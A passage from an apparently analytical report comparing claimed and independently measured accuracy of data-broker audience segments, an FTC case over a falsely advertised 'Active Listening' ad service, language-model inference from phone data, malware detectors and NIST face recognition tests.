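The 24.4% for men aged 25 to 54 was compared with a base rate that doesn't match it for most brokers. The researchers lacked these brokers' data on the top of the age range, so they counted only men aged 25 to 44 but kept the base rate for the full range. Men aged 25 to 44 make up about 18% of internet users by the same statistics, and against that base rate the lift would be about 1.36 rather than 0.92. Some brokers did have data for the full range, so the right figure lies somewhere in between, and the average broker was probably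 a little better than random selection.

The averages also give every broker equal weight, whether the researchers tested 63 of its cookies or 14,000. Weighting by the number of cookies hardly changes the results for gender (44.2%) or for men of the specified age (24.6%). But it lowers precision for the age segments, from 25.7% to about 19% for ages 25 to 34 and from 32.0% to about 22% for ages 35 to 44, because the few brokers with very large samples did worse than those with small samples. The lift for ages 25 to 34 then almost disappears.

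Geyik and colleagues got better results for age in a test that Turn ran for its own purposes. They bought advertisements aimed at each of ten age bands from one broker, which they describe as one of the better ones, and asked an independent measurement agency who had seen them. Between 29% and 49% of the users were in the targeted band, far more than chance would produce. In each of the eight youngest bands, 18% to 25% of users were one band older than the target, and far fewer were one band younger. This would be expected if the broker had once recorded people's ages correctly and not updated them.

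The segments that brokers sell are probably close to random on average rather than worse than random, with large differences between brokers. In the Pureprofile test, one broker's "male" segment had a precision of 62.7% and another's had 25.7%. The published results don't name the brokers, so advertisers can't use them to choose one. Even a good broker's record is a limited guide, since Geyik and colleagues found that segments from the same broker varied a lot in quality.

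### Whether a segment is worth its price

Neumann and colleagues also compared the gain from targeting with its full cost, including the broker's fee and the charges of the companies that place the ads. They estimated that an ordinary banner ad costs $4.20 per thousand impressions with targeting and $1.67 without. A video ad costs $18.90 with targeting and $11.98 without, by the same estimates.

In the first test, 590 of every 1,000 targeted impressions were useful, meaning they reached a man aged 25 to 54, compared with 265 of every 1,000 untargeted ones. At these prices, a thousand useful banner impressions cost about $7.10 with targeting and $6.30 without, so targeting loses money on banners because untargeted space is so cheap. Targeting saves money on video, where a thousand useful impressions cost about $32 with it and $45 without, because the fixed fee for data is small compared with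 the price of the space.

An advertiser breaks even when the lift equals the ratio of the two prices, which is 2.51 for banners and 1.58 for video. None of the brokers' own segments in the table reaches 2.51, and only two, ages 35 to 44 and fitness, exceed 1.58. The calculation treats every impression outside the target as worthless, which is wrong for a charity that would also accept a donation from a 60-year-old woman outside its target. It also uses average prices from around 2017, and individual contracts vary widely.

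### Rarer targets: people who buy IT for their employers

Broker segments might be more useful for reaching a rare audience, because there is more room to improve on random targeting. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, tested this with a large technology company that wanted to reach IT decision-makers in the United States. They bought segments from five brokers between September 2019 and April 2020.

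Two of the brokers sold lists of named people, with job titles and contact details, which a matching service then had to link to cookies. The other three inferred people's jobs from online behaviour. To check the labels, the researchers used websites that lock an article or game until the visitor completes a survey. The survey asked whether the visitor helped to identify IT needs, choose suppliers or sign contracts. They counted anyone with even a minor role in one of these tasks as a decision-maker.

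The researchers also measured a base rate, which the 2016 tests had not done, by giving the survey to 600 random visitors to the same group of websites. Of those visitors, 16% were decision-makers. The two brokers with named lists scored 18.2% and 16.1%, not significantly different from chance. The three that inferred jobs scored 11.0%, 9.5% and 9.4%, and as a group did significantly worse than chance.

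The evidence for "worse than random" is much stronger for these three brokers, though bad inference may not be the only cause. Brokers cannot easily follow people whose browsers block tracking cookies. About half of the random visitors used such a browser, compared with 7% to 28% of the people in the segments. People in the segments were also older, and many had no job, probably because they had retired. The brokers may therefore have been choosing from a group with fewer decision-makers. Whatever the cause, an advertiser would have paid extra and reached fewer of the right people.

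Further checks suggested why even the named lists did so poorly. Important details such as job function or location were wrong for most people on them, and the matching services appeared to have linked some profiles to the wrong cookies. Information websites collected from their own visitors, such as age or the topics they read about, did better than any of the specialised segments.

### Attributes on Facebook, and whose profiles are wrong

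Until October 2018, Facebook let advertisers target its users with data from outside brokers. Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, used this feature to find out which attributes the brokers had assigned to individual people. They created a separate advertisement for each of the 507 broker attributes available in the United States, hid a code number in the text of each, and aimed all of them at volunteers. If a volunteer saw the advertisement for "likely to buy a truck", for example, a broker must have assigned them that attribute. A browser extension recorded the codes, and the volunteers then rated the attributes.

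The survey's 183 respondents rated 1,432 broker attributes, calling 40.6% "completely accurate" and 40.5% "not at all accurate". Facebook's own inferences did better, with 51.7% rated "completely accurate" and 25.3% "not at all accurate". Respondents said that only about a quarter of the broker attributes with errors had ever described them well, so outdated information does not explain most of the errors.

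Accuracy varied by subject. Volunteers rated 26% of attributes about purchasing habits as not at all accurate, compared with 47% for income and wealth, 61% for cars and 67% for the size or industry of a person's employer. One unemployed student was listed as a top executive. Purchasing data may be better because brokers can get it from shops' loyalty cards, which record what people buy.

Most of the volunteers were under 45, so the exact percentages may not hold for older people. The audit also has no base rates, so nobody can calculate lift from its ratings. A rating of "completely accurate" means much more for a rare attribute than for one that fits most people. Some errors may have come from linking a broker's file to the wrong Facebook account, though Venkatadri and colleagues think this was uncommon because Facebook matched people by email address or phone number.

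In the slides for *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann and Tucker report that brokers are more likely to profile someone correctly if that person is richer, more educated or a homeowner. The slides do not give the size of the difference. Venkatadri and colleagues found a similar pattern in coverage. The broker Acxiom had data on at least 80% of Facebook users in 64% of US counties, but reached that level in only 14% of the poorest tenth of counties. Neumann and Tucker suggest that privacy, in the sense of worrying about accurate profiles, is a concern of the rich, while poorer people may have more to fear from inaccurate ones.

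### Recent evidence and the brokers' replies

All these tests used data from 2020 or earlier. Neumann, who has measured more of these profiles than almost anyone, told The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers* that in 2024 the profiles many brokers sold showed "no improvement over what we measured eight years ago". This was an emailed comment, not a published result. Corpus and Koenecke note that large advertising platforms don't publish estimates of how accurate their demographic labels are, and that outside audits disagree.

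Brokers also trade in identifiers other than cookies, such as home IP addresses, which they use to link devices to a household. Scott McKinley, who evaluated brokers' data at Nielsen, told The Record that one IP address can represent a whole apartment complex and that the data he checked was "half wrong all the time". He later founded Truthset, which sells brokers help with data quality, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

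Jordan Abbott, Acxiom's chief privacy officer, told The Record that the company wants to be as accurate as possible but that its inferences are "informed guesses". Abbott was more worried about wrong guesses in decisions on credit or benefits than in advertising. That distinction is reasonable, but an advertiser who buys a segment called "males 25 to 54" still can't tell from its name or price how accurate it is.

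Brokers also have a financial incentive to assign labels liberally, because they earn money each time an advertiser uses one, so a person with more labels can bring in more revenue. Arielle Garcia, a former privacy chief at a large advertising agency, told The Record that one person appeared in segments for both likely Republican donors and likely Democratic donors. A broker's file on Garcia described her as a Southeast Asian single mother of two, though she is married, has no children and has no Asian ancestry.

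The same incentive affects how much evidence brokers require before applying a label. Suppose a broker has a segment of one million browsers with a precision of 60%. By accepting weaker evidence, it could expand the segment to three million with a precision of 35%. The fee per thousand impressions would stay the same, so the broker could earn up to three times as much, while each advertiser would get a less accurate segment and probably never find out. McKinley said that brokers have "scale targets" that push them to do this. Advertisers could weaken the incentive by testing segments and no longer buying the bad ones, but testing each of the hundreds of thousands of data sources on offer costs too much.

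### The "Active Listening" case

Some sellers have also made false claims about where their inferences come from. In 2023 Cox Media Group, a US media and marketing company, began offering small businesses a service called Active Listening. The company said AI could detect when people near phones, televisions and smart speakers talked about needing a product, and add them to a list of prospects. Its website said: "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI." Customers could reserve an exclusive territory with a radius of 10 or 20 miles.

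When the sales pitch became public in 2024, the blogger Willison (2026) guessed that "active listening" was just an impressive name for ordinary ad targeting. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later reached a similar conclusion. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, the service used no voice data, and Cox bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The lists covered the whole country, and only a fraction of the people on them lived near the customer.

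When customers doubted that the service could work, Cox had its employees name Amazon, Google and Samsung as sources of voice data. When customers asked whether it was legal, employees said people had opted in by accepting the terms of service of their apps and devices. The FTC rejected that argument and added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting people's conversations without proper consent would itself have broken the law.

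On 27 August 2026, the FTC (2026) announced final orders against Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. Cox must pay $880,000 and the others $25,000 each. According to Rijo (2026), the orders last 20 years, and the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The orders bar them from misrepresenting the features of their advertising services, their use of voice data, their ability to target ads to a particular area, or whether people have consented.

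The FTC did not need to measure the precision of the lists, because the claim about how the product worked was false whatever the lists contained. A case against a broker that really does analyse browsing records, but sells a segment in which only a quarter of the people match the label, would have been harder. Cox's customers could have discovered part of the problem by checking where the people on their lists lived, but they could not have learned from a list of names whether those people had been talking about new windows or a leaking roof.

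### Inferences from the data on a phone

Real products could soon infer much more about people than they can from cookies. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes PRIVA-SEE, a research prototype built to find out what an advertising company could learn from a phone. The app asks for access to the user's contacts, calendar, location and at least ten photos. From this data, it generates possible inferences about the user's health, politics, money and relationships, using two openly available language models that Meta released in 2024. It then selects the five that seem most likely to be sensitive, specific and correct.

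The app showed each of 465 paid US volunteers the five inferences about them. The volunteers rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. Some of the accurate ones were very personal, such as a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and the name of the medication. Others were vague, such as that a user was a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income.

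Many of the errors resembled those of data brokers. Wrong assumptions about income were the most common, often based on the user's neighbourhood. In one case, the model inferred that a user rode or owned a horse, but the person in the photograph was the user's daughter.

Radway and colleagues compare their 48.8% with the 24.4% that Neumann and colleagues found for brokers, and describe their own figure as a lower bound on what a large company could achieve. A company with more data and newer models might well do better. But the comparison does not show that PRIVA-SEE is twice as accurate as a broker. The brokers had to answer a fixed question, whether a browser belonged to a man in a certain age range, while PRIVA-SEE could select its questions and keep the five answers that looked best. A broker's precision would also rise if it could sell only the labels it was surest of.

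People usually know whether they take a certain medicine or have a child, so user ratings are good evidence of whether such statements are true. Ratings are less reliable for things people don't track closely, such as their net worth or past purchases. Some volunteers also liked being overestimated, which might make their ratings more generous. One was happy for people to believe an inflated estimate of their income.

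Users' ratings don't show how much more accurate PRIVA-SEE's inferences were than chance. About 24% of the inferences concerned "you or someone close to you", and a statement about the health of anyone in a person's circle is much more likely to be true by chance than one about that person alone. One way to estimate the base rate would be to show each user a few harmless inferences that the app had written for somebody else. If users rated 30% of those as accurate, the study's 48.8% would represent a lift of about 1.6, and if they rated 5% as accurate, the lift would be nearly 10. Radway and colleagues did not include such a comparison, so the lift is unknown. The ratings also don't measure recall, because users saw five inferences and the study did not count the facts that the models had missed.

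## Malware detection: near-perfect ratings and lower independent results

Antivirus products get far more outside testing than audience segments do. Commercial laboratories test dozens of them several times a year and publish each product's scores. In these tests the products typically stop more than 99% of malware, which is software written to do harm, such as stealing data or locking files for ransom. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ran two large experiments between 2020 and 2023, in which most of the products tested caught roughly half of the malware or less. Both sets of figures can be right, because the tests used different files under different conditions.

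### How a detector recognises malware

The oldest method, signature matching, compares a file with a database of known malware. A signature can be a hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents) or a distinctive fragment of the program. Signatures rarely raise false alarms, because a harmless file is unlikely to match one. But customers' programs can't recognise new malware until the vendor has obtained a sample and sent out a signature.

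Machine-learned detectors work from general patterns instead. The developer converts each training file into a list of features, such as the system functions it calls, and trains a model to separate malicious files from harmless ones. The model can then flag a file that resembles earlier malware but doesn't exactly match any of it.

Both kinds of detector can use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file, often inside an isolated virtual computer called a sandbox, and monitors what it does. Many products combine several methods and also query the vendor's servers about suspicious files, which is called a cloud look-up.

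Sellers promote learned detectors mainly for their ability to catch zero-day files, meaning malicious files that nobody has seen before. ("Zero-day" also describes software flaws unknown to the software's maker.) Buyers are paying for correct judgements about files that did not exist when the developer trained the model.

### The commercial ratings

Ratings from commercial laboratories almost fully support that claim. AV-TEST, a German testing company, scores products out of six for protection. In AV-TEST's *The best Windows antivirus software for business users* (2022), which covers March and April of that year, 17 of 20 products scored 6 and the other three scored 5.5. The industry average for detecting zero-day files was 99.8%. For home products tested in the same two months, its *Product Review and Certification Report* (2022) gives industry averages of 99.5% on 408 zero-day samples and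 100% on 21,784 samples of widespread malware.

Recent scores are just as high. All 16 products scored 6 for protection in AV-TEST's *The best Windows antivirus software for business users* (2026), which covers July and August. *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* (Selinger, 2026) reports that seven of 16 products stopped all of the nearly 25,000 malware samples in the March and April round. The laboratory also copied nearly 1.5 million harmless files to the test computers, and no product wrongly flagged more than one of them.

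The scores are so close together that the ratings are of little use for choosing between products. In a 2018 report on its own results, Microsoft said that its antivirus had stopped 5,678 of 5,680 samples and ranked 11th out of 15. The tests also use too few samples of new malware to separate the best products. A product that misses none of 408 samples could still have a true miss rate as high as 0.7% (with 95% confidence), so a perfect score is hard to distinguish from the 99.5% average.

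### The first Oak Ridge experiment

*Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020, revised 2022) tested four products for an organisation that wanted to know whether machine-learning detectors were worth buying. Two run on individual computers. One of these uses only signatures, and the other, according to its vendor, uses only machine learning. The remaining two monitor network traffic and rebuild files from it. Both use machine learning, one with static analysis and some signatures, the other with dynamic analysis.

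The team sent each product 3,536 files, of which 2,554 were malicious. Most of the malware came from VirusShare, a public archive, but the team made 403 zero-day programs itself and kept them away from any computer with internet access. The test also included 199 polyglots, files valid as more than one type, such as an image and a program.

| | Signatures, on the computer | Learned, on the computer | Learned, static, on the network | Learned, dynamic, on the network |
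|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, all malware | 34% | 34% | 55% | 54% |
| Public Windows programs, 32-bit | 51% | 86% | 69% | 64% |
| Public Windows programs, 64-bit | 23% | 78% | 83% | 76% |
| Zero-day Windows programs | 3% | 49% | 40% | 55% |
| Microsoft Office files | 78% | 0% | 87% | 74% |
| PDF files | 51% | 0% | 51% | 57% |
| Java archives | 9% | 0% | 25% | 21% |
| Polyglots | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
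| False positive rate | 0% | 3.0% | 6.4% | 0.7% |

The machine-learning product that ran on the computer flagged no documents, Java archives or polyglots, which made up just over half of the malware. Its recall on Windows programs was about 70%. Its vendor had promised to judge only "certain file types", so its overall recall of 34% partly reflects files it was never meant to judge. The dynamic network product caught about a fifth of the Java archives, although its vendor listed them as a supported file type.

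The network products' detection rates also depended on how a file arrived. The products caught most of 200 samples sent over the web, and the dynamic product did even better with email. When the team sent the same files by other routes, the products caught few or none. Neither product detected any files on one of these routes, which one vendor had said its product covered.

Combining products raised the detection rate, but only to 67% with all four. Any network product paired with one installed on the computer caught about 60% of the malware.

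Bridges and colleagues describe the precision of all four products as nearly perfect, at 96% to 100%. But 72% of the test files were malicious, which makes high precision easy to achieve. For its cost estimates, the team assumed that 1.16% of the files on a real network are malicious, a figure from an earlier study. At that base rate, the same recall and false positive rates would give a precision of about 47% for the dynamic network product, 12% for the learned product on the computer and 9% for the static network product. Only the signature product raised no false alarms in the test, so its precision would stay at 100%. False alarms should be rarer in ordinary use, because the team deliberately included harmless programs that detectors often mistake for malware.

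### AI ATAC 1

The US Navy then funded a larger test as a prize contest. In *AI ATAC 1*, Bridges, Weber and colleagues (2023) report results for eight tools on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. Four vendors entered learned products that run on the protected computer. For comparison, the team added two signature products, a dynamic network product and a standalone learned algorithm from a security company.

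For each file, the team's software started a fresh virtual computer with one of the tools installed, delivered the file and waited about 90 seconds to see whether the tool would detect it by static analysis. The software then ran the file and waited another 90 seconds. Testing the eight tools took 800,000 trials, which would have lasted about four and a half years if run one at a time. The team ran about 2,000 at once and finished in about five days.

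The mix of file types roughly matched what people submit to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of commercial detectors. Just over half of the malicious files were Windows programs, including about 1,000 zero-day files that the Oak Ridge researchers made.

| Tool | Recall, all malware | Recall, public Windows programs | Recall, zero-day Windows programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned 1 | 45% | 81% | 46% |
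| Learned 2 | 47% | 88% | 40% |
| Learned 3 | 51% | 60% | 38% |
| Learned 4 | 46% | 71% | 28% |
| Learned, on the network | 79% | 91% | 59% |
| Learned algorithm | 60% | 94% | 60% |
| Signatures 1 | 49% | 68% | 4% |
| Signatures 2 | 65% | 77% | 4% |

The learned tools caught 45% of the zero-day files on average, about eleven times as many as the signature tools. The sales claim is therefore partly true, because learned detectors recognise some malware that no one has catalogued and signatures almost never do. But every learned tool did worse on zero-day files than on public ones, and most missed more than half of the zero-day files. About 23% of the zero-day files got past all eight tools, compared with 2% of the public ones.

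On malware that was already public, machine learning gave no consistent advantage. One signature-based product had higher overall recall than any of the four contest entries because it also detected many malicious web pages, PDFs and Office documents. The first machine-learning tool in the table detected only malicious Windows programs and compressed files.

Precision was between 98.9% and 99.98%, this time with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. If only 1.16% of files were malicious, precision would fall to about 51% for the learned algorithm but only to 98% for the best contest entry. Two tools with almost identical precision in the balanced test would therefore give an analyst very different numbers of false alarms.

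The team combined recall, speed and false alarms into one figure by estimating what each of the six products that run on the computer would cost its owner in a year, including damage from missed malware. The signature product with 65% recall was cheapest, but that result depends heavily on how harmful new malware is. If 1% of malware is new, and each new file can do at least $35,500 of damage compared with $1,000 for a known one, the learned products start to become cheaper. The team had no good data on either number and thinks its totals are too high, so the break-even point is only rough.

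### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Bridges and colleagues suspect that the commercial tests are too easy. They point out that a test in which nearly every product gets full marks can't show which products are better. The laboratories could reply that the Oak Ridge tests were unrealistically hard. Neither side has run the other's files, but *Malware Protection Test* (2026) allows a rough comparison. For that report, AV-Comparatives, another commercial laboratory, tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 malware samples in March 2026 and published the results for each stage.

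| Stage | Average caught | Lowest product |
|---|---|---|
| Scan without an internet connection | 91.2% | 56.1% |
| Scan with an internet connection | 96.8% | 88.2% |
| Scan with a connection, then run any file that the scans missed | 99.79% | 99.09% |

Much of the gap comes from differences in file type. Almost half of the malware in AI ATAC 1 was in formats other than Windows programs, and several tools ignored most of it. The eight tools caught an average of 79% of the public malicious Windows programs, which is much closer than their overall recall to AV-Comparatives' 91% for offline scans.

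Cloud look-ups explain more of the gap. Neither Oak Ridge experiment allowed an internet connection, while both commercial laboratories let products contact their vendors' servers. Some products depend on the connection far more than others. Panda's recall in the AV-Comparatives test was 56% offline and 88% online, while ESET's barely changed. Microsoft's antivirus detected only 60.3% of samples offline in March 2022, according to Neowin's *AV-Comparatives finds Microsoft Defender has one of the poorest offline detection rates* (2022), although its online results were among the best. By March 2026, its offline detection rate was 89.2%.

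Running the files matters even more in the last stage of the table. When AV-Comparatives ran the malware that had got past every scan, the products stopped more than 90% of it, because many of them watch for suspicious behaviour and can undo the changes a program makes. In the first Oak Ridge experiment, nobody ran the files on the protected computers. In AI ATAC 1, the team ran them without an internet connection and did not check that they worked as intended. Some malware does nothing when it cannot reach the internet or when it detects a test environment. A product that watches behaviour would then have had nothing to detect, and the user would have come to no harm.

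The tests also used different kinds of malware samples. AV-Comparatives looks for recent samples that are common among users, and groups similar ones so that a single piece of malware doesn't dominate the test. The Oak Ridge team took most of its samples from a public archive and did not report how old they were. It didn't check that every file labelled malicious was malicious, so some of the apparent misses in AI ATAC 1 may have been harmless files. Users are more likely to encounter common malware than a random file from an archive, so AV-Comparatives' samples are better evidence about everyday risk.

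"Zero-day" means different things in the two sets of results. AV-TEST's *Endurance test of 15 security solutions for corporate users*, from October 2025, describes its zero-day samples as malware that keeps emerging online or in emails. Criminals may already have sent such a file to thousands of people, and a vendor whose software runs on millions of computers may have seen it before the laboratory did. No vendor could have seen the Oak Ridge files. The 99.8% average therefore applies to malware in its first hours or days of circulation, while the 28% to 60% for learned tools applies to malware on its first appearance anywhere, with no help from the cloud.

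Nobody seems to know how often a typical company encounters previously unseen malware. Most criminals probably reuse their malware, but a spy agency targeting one company may write something new for it. Selinger notes that attackers now use AI to adapt their malware more quickly, which could make previously unseen files more common.

### Testing on files from the training period

Developers who test their own learned detectors can also get near-perfect scores by ignoring when each app appeared. In research on malware in Android apps, some papers reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) concluded in *TESSERACT* that many such scores were inflated for this reason.

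Testing a malware detector on a random held-back portion of the files causes leakage, because criminals release many slightly different versions of the same program. If 100 variants of a new program appear in June, a random split might put 80 in the training set and 20 in the test set, and the model will probably recognise the 20 because they look like the 80. But a customer who encountered the first variant on 1 June would have had a model trained on none of them. A test reproduces that customer's situation only if every training file is older than every test file.

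*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same work, repeats the analysis on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The researchers trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each later month. Once they removed unrealistic conditions, including ignoring time order, the performance of well-known detectors fell by up to 50%. They also propose a measure called AUT (area under time), which averages a detector's score over the months of the test, so that a detector that starts well but decays quickly scores lower than one that continues to perform well.

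The other main source of inflation was the share of malware in the test set. Estimates of how many Android apps are malicious range from about 6% to 16%, and Kan and colleagues used 10%. A test set with far more malware inflates precision, and therefore F1, for the same reason that the Oak Ridge precision figures are inflated.

Even these stricter tests are probably a little too easy. Kan and colleagues labeled an app harmless if no detector on VirusTotal had flagged it and malicious if at least four had, so the ground truth is the shared opinion of existing antivirus products. They also left out the ambiguous apps in between, which removed the hardest cases.

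The TESSERACT papers tested published research methods rather than commercial products, and most of their data came from Android. Kan and colleagues found that performance decayed less over time for Windows programs and PDF files, so the 50% figure should not be applied to an office antivirus product. Commercial vendors also retrain and update their products, as the papers recommend. The papers still show why a vendor's accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the dates of its training and test files. Arp and colleagues later listed ignoring these dates among the errors in their survey of security research.

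In tests of finished products, it also matters whether the malware was collected before the products were last updated. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting malware at the start of February 2026 and tested fully updated products at the start of March, so vendors had about a month to learn about even the newest sample. This is a reasonable test of protection against malware in circulation, but it can't support a claim about new malware. In AI ATAC 1, the developers may well have trained their models on some of the public malware, but they could not have trained on the researchers' own zero-day files. This difference probably explains part of the second learned tool's drop from 88% to 40%, although the zero-day files may also have been harder to detect for other reasons.

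### What the laboratories and vendors say

The commercial laboratories are more cautious about their scores than the vendors who advertise them. AV-Comparatives advises readers not to choose a product based on a single test or even a single type of test. It also warned in its *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2022* that a score of 100% means only that a product blocked all the widespread samples in that test, not that it will stop every threat on the web.

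Since the start of 2026, AV-Comparatives has also made its tests harder by removing some of the samples that every product detects, starting with the oldest. It penalizes false alarms by lowering a product's award. In March 2026 the number of false alarms ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda, a much wider spread than in the protection scores. F-Secure and TotalAV stopped the most malware but missed the top award because each had 19 false alarms.

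Ten of the 20 products tested share just three detection engines. Avast, AVG and Norton use the same engine and got identical scores. A company that installs two products with the same engine may gain very little extra protection.

A certificate is less informative than the score behind it. To get AV-Comparatives' approval for business products in July 2026, a product had to catch at least 90% of samples in the malware test and raise no false alarms on common business software, according to AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026). Fifteen of 16 products were approved, according to AAP's *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026). The best caught at least 99.8% of the 1,000 samples, but a product that caught only 90% could have qualified for the same certificate.

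Vendors argue that tests of a single component underrate the protection a customer gets from a whole suite. When Microsoft's antivirus missed two samples in 2018, Arafeh, a manager on its research team, wrote that at least three other parts of the company's security suite would have detected or blocked each one in a real attack. That is plausible, but Microsoft ran the test itself, after it knew which samples its antivirus had missed. A customer with only the antivirus would not have had the other parts.

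Vendors can also influence the commercial tests in small ways. Some asked AV-Comparatives to test their free antivirus rather than their full security suite. AV-TEST runs business products with settings that the vendor supplies, so a business that uses different settings may get different results. The Oak Ridge team also let vendors help install and configure their products, so poor configuration is unlikely to explain the low recall.

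### Results without product names

The Oak Ridge papers don't name any of the products. For the first experiment, vendors supplied licences on condition of anonymity, and the team altered the prices slightly so that readers could not identify the vendors. The rules of the Navy contest also required anonymity. These terms are less restrictive than the law school's licence that Ho and colleagues describe, which would have prohibited testing, but they still prevent buyers from learning how a particular product performed.

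A buyer can learn from the papers that one machine-learning product ignored every PDF and that another tool caught 95% of the malicious ones, but not the name of either product. The vendor of the weaker product therefore loses no sales and has little reason to improve it, and the vendor of the better one can't advertise its result. The only scores a buyer can match to a product come from tests in which almost every product does well.

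The research may not have been possible without anonymity, since the team depended on vendors for licences and technical help. Buyers could still use the results to decide what to ask a vendor, such as which file types its product judges, how much it detects without an internet connection, and how it did on files newer than its last update. Bridges and colleagues recommend that companies planning to use two products first test them on different file types, to make sure they don't both miss the same malware.

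### How much still applies in 2026

The Oak Ridge recall figures are for products that are now several years old, some of which ran on Windows 7, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on current ones. Offline detection in particular may have improved a good deal, as Microsoft's has. The figures are therefore not good evidence that antivirus software sold in 2026 misses half of all malware.

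The difference between signatures and learned detection on new files should last longer, because vendors cannot issue a signature for a file that nobody has found, however quickly they issue others. Some products also still depend on an internet connection, as Panda's results show. This matters most for factory and power-plant systems that their owners keep off the internet. In January 2026, AV-Comparatives ran a certification test for these buyers in which products had to stop attacks without a connection.

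Recent commercial tests still provide little evidence about files that nobody has seen before. AV-TEST's *17 endpoint security packages for Windows 11 put to the test* describes a larger zero-day set of nearly 1,400 samples in spring 2025, which makes the scores more precise but doesn't make the files newer. SE Labs, a British laboratory, adds targeted attacks to its tests, but those in the second quarter of 2026 used "well established techniques", according to AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026). A current test with newly written files, an internet connection and named products would show buyers how much of the remaining gap the cloud closes.

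## Facial recognition: benchmark scores and results in use

The US standards institute, NIST, tests named face recognition products on photographs their developers have not seen and publishes the error rates. Identity is well suited to testing because official records can usually establish who is in a photograph, whereas there is no such reference answer for the emotions or political views that other products claim to read from a face. The best face recognition products now make very few errors in NIST's tests, but they do less well with cameras in a busy street. Some of the worst failures come later, when people treat a match as proof.

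### Checking one identity and searching a list

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face, and scores how similar two templates are. A score at or above a chosen threshold counts as a match.

Customers use these scores for two tasks. Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a face with a single claimed identity, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a face with every photograph on a watchlist or in a database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines a separate pair of error rates for each task.

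| | Verification | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the right person | False non-match rate: the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold | False negative identification rate: the share of searches for listed people that fail to return the right record |
| Accepting the wrong person | False match rate: the share of different-person pairs that reach the threshold | False positive identification rate: the share of searches for unlisted people that return anybody |

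Police reports often call the false positive identification rate the false alert rate. Recall is 100% minus the false negative identification rate.

Identification is harder because every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. As long as the rates are small, the false alert rate is roughly the false match rate multiplied by the number of photographs. A false match rate of one in a million is very safe at a passport gate, but with the same threshold and a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, about 1.8% of unlisted passers-by would set off a false alert. Sellers therefore can't use a verification score to support a claim about a watchlist.

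### NIST's continuing evaluation

NIST has accepted entries to its face recognition tests continuously since 2017. Developers send closed-source prototype software, and NIST runs it on images it withholds from them, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020). Each developer can submit a new version every four months under NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). Developers must also show high accuracy at verification before entering the identification tests, a condition NIST (2019) set when those tests became continuous.

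The images come mostly from US government work: police mugshots, visa applications, webcam pictures taken by border officers, and pictures from unattended immigration kiosks. By October 2026, NIST's verification table listed 451 developers. One of them, Neurotechnology, published the scores as of 19 October in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026). The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the software failed to match.

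| Images compared | Best, October 2026 | Median developer, October 2026 | Best, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 0.20% | 0.44% | 0.21% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 0.19% | 0.61% | 0.19% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 0.14% | 0.78% | 0.16% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45° apart | 0.24% | 3.85% | 0.31% |
| Two border photos | 0.28% | 4.70% | 0.32% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 3.34% | 13.17% | 3.94% |

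NIST sets the threshold so that the false match rate is one in 100,000 for the mugshot and kiosk rows and one in a million for the others. The best scores on good photographs have barely changed since 2023, probably because there is little room left for improvement.

The difference between developers matters more than the trend. The median developer misses about twice as many mugshot pairs as the best one, but 17 times as many border photograph pairs. "Tested by NIST" is therefore a weak claim unless the seller also gives the score and the type of image. Iris ID, a newcomer in early 2026, ranked 112th on border photographs with a miss rate of 1.08%, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. That is nearly four times the best developer's rate in October.

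For identification, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one of a database of 12 million people. It also ranked first at matching visa and border photographs, with over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry. The announcement doesn't give error rates. For scale, Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* (2023) reports that the best algorithm in March 2023 missed 0.12% of people when searching 12 million mugshots, with a false alert rate of 0.3%.

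These results are excellent, and the evidence is strong because the tests are independent and measure identity itself rather than a proxy. The best algorithms are well validated for matching mugshots, visa photographs and supervised border photographs.

### What the scores leave out

NIST's current verification tests use only images of people standing in front of an official camera. Even among these, results are much worse for images taken at kiosks, where people look down at a touchscreen and the fixed camera cuts off part of some faces. The March 2023 tests also included pairs of press photographs of people who were not posing, and the best algorithm failed to match 2.93% of those pairs. The six scenarios in the October 2026 tests include neither such photographs nor surveillance video.

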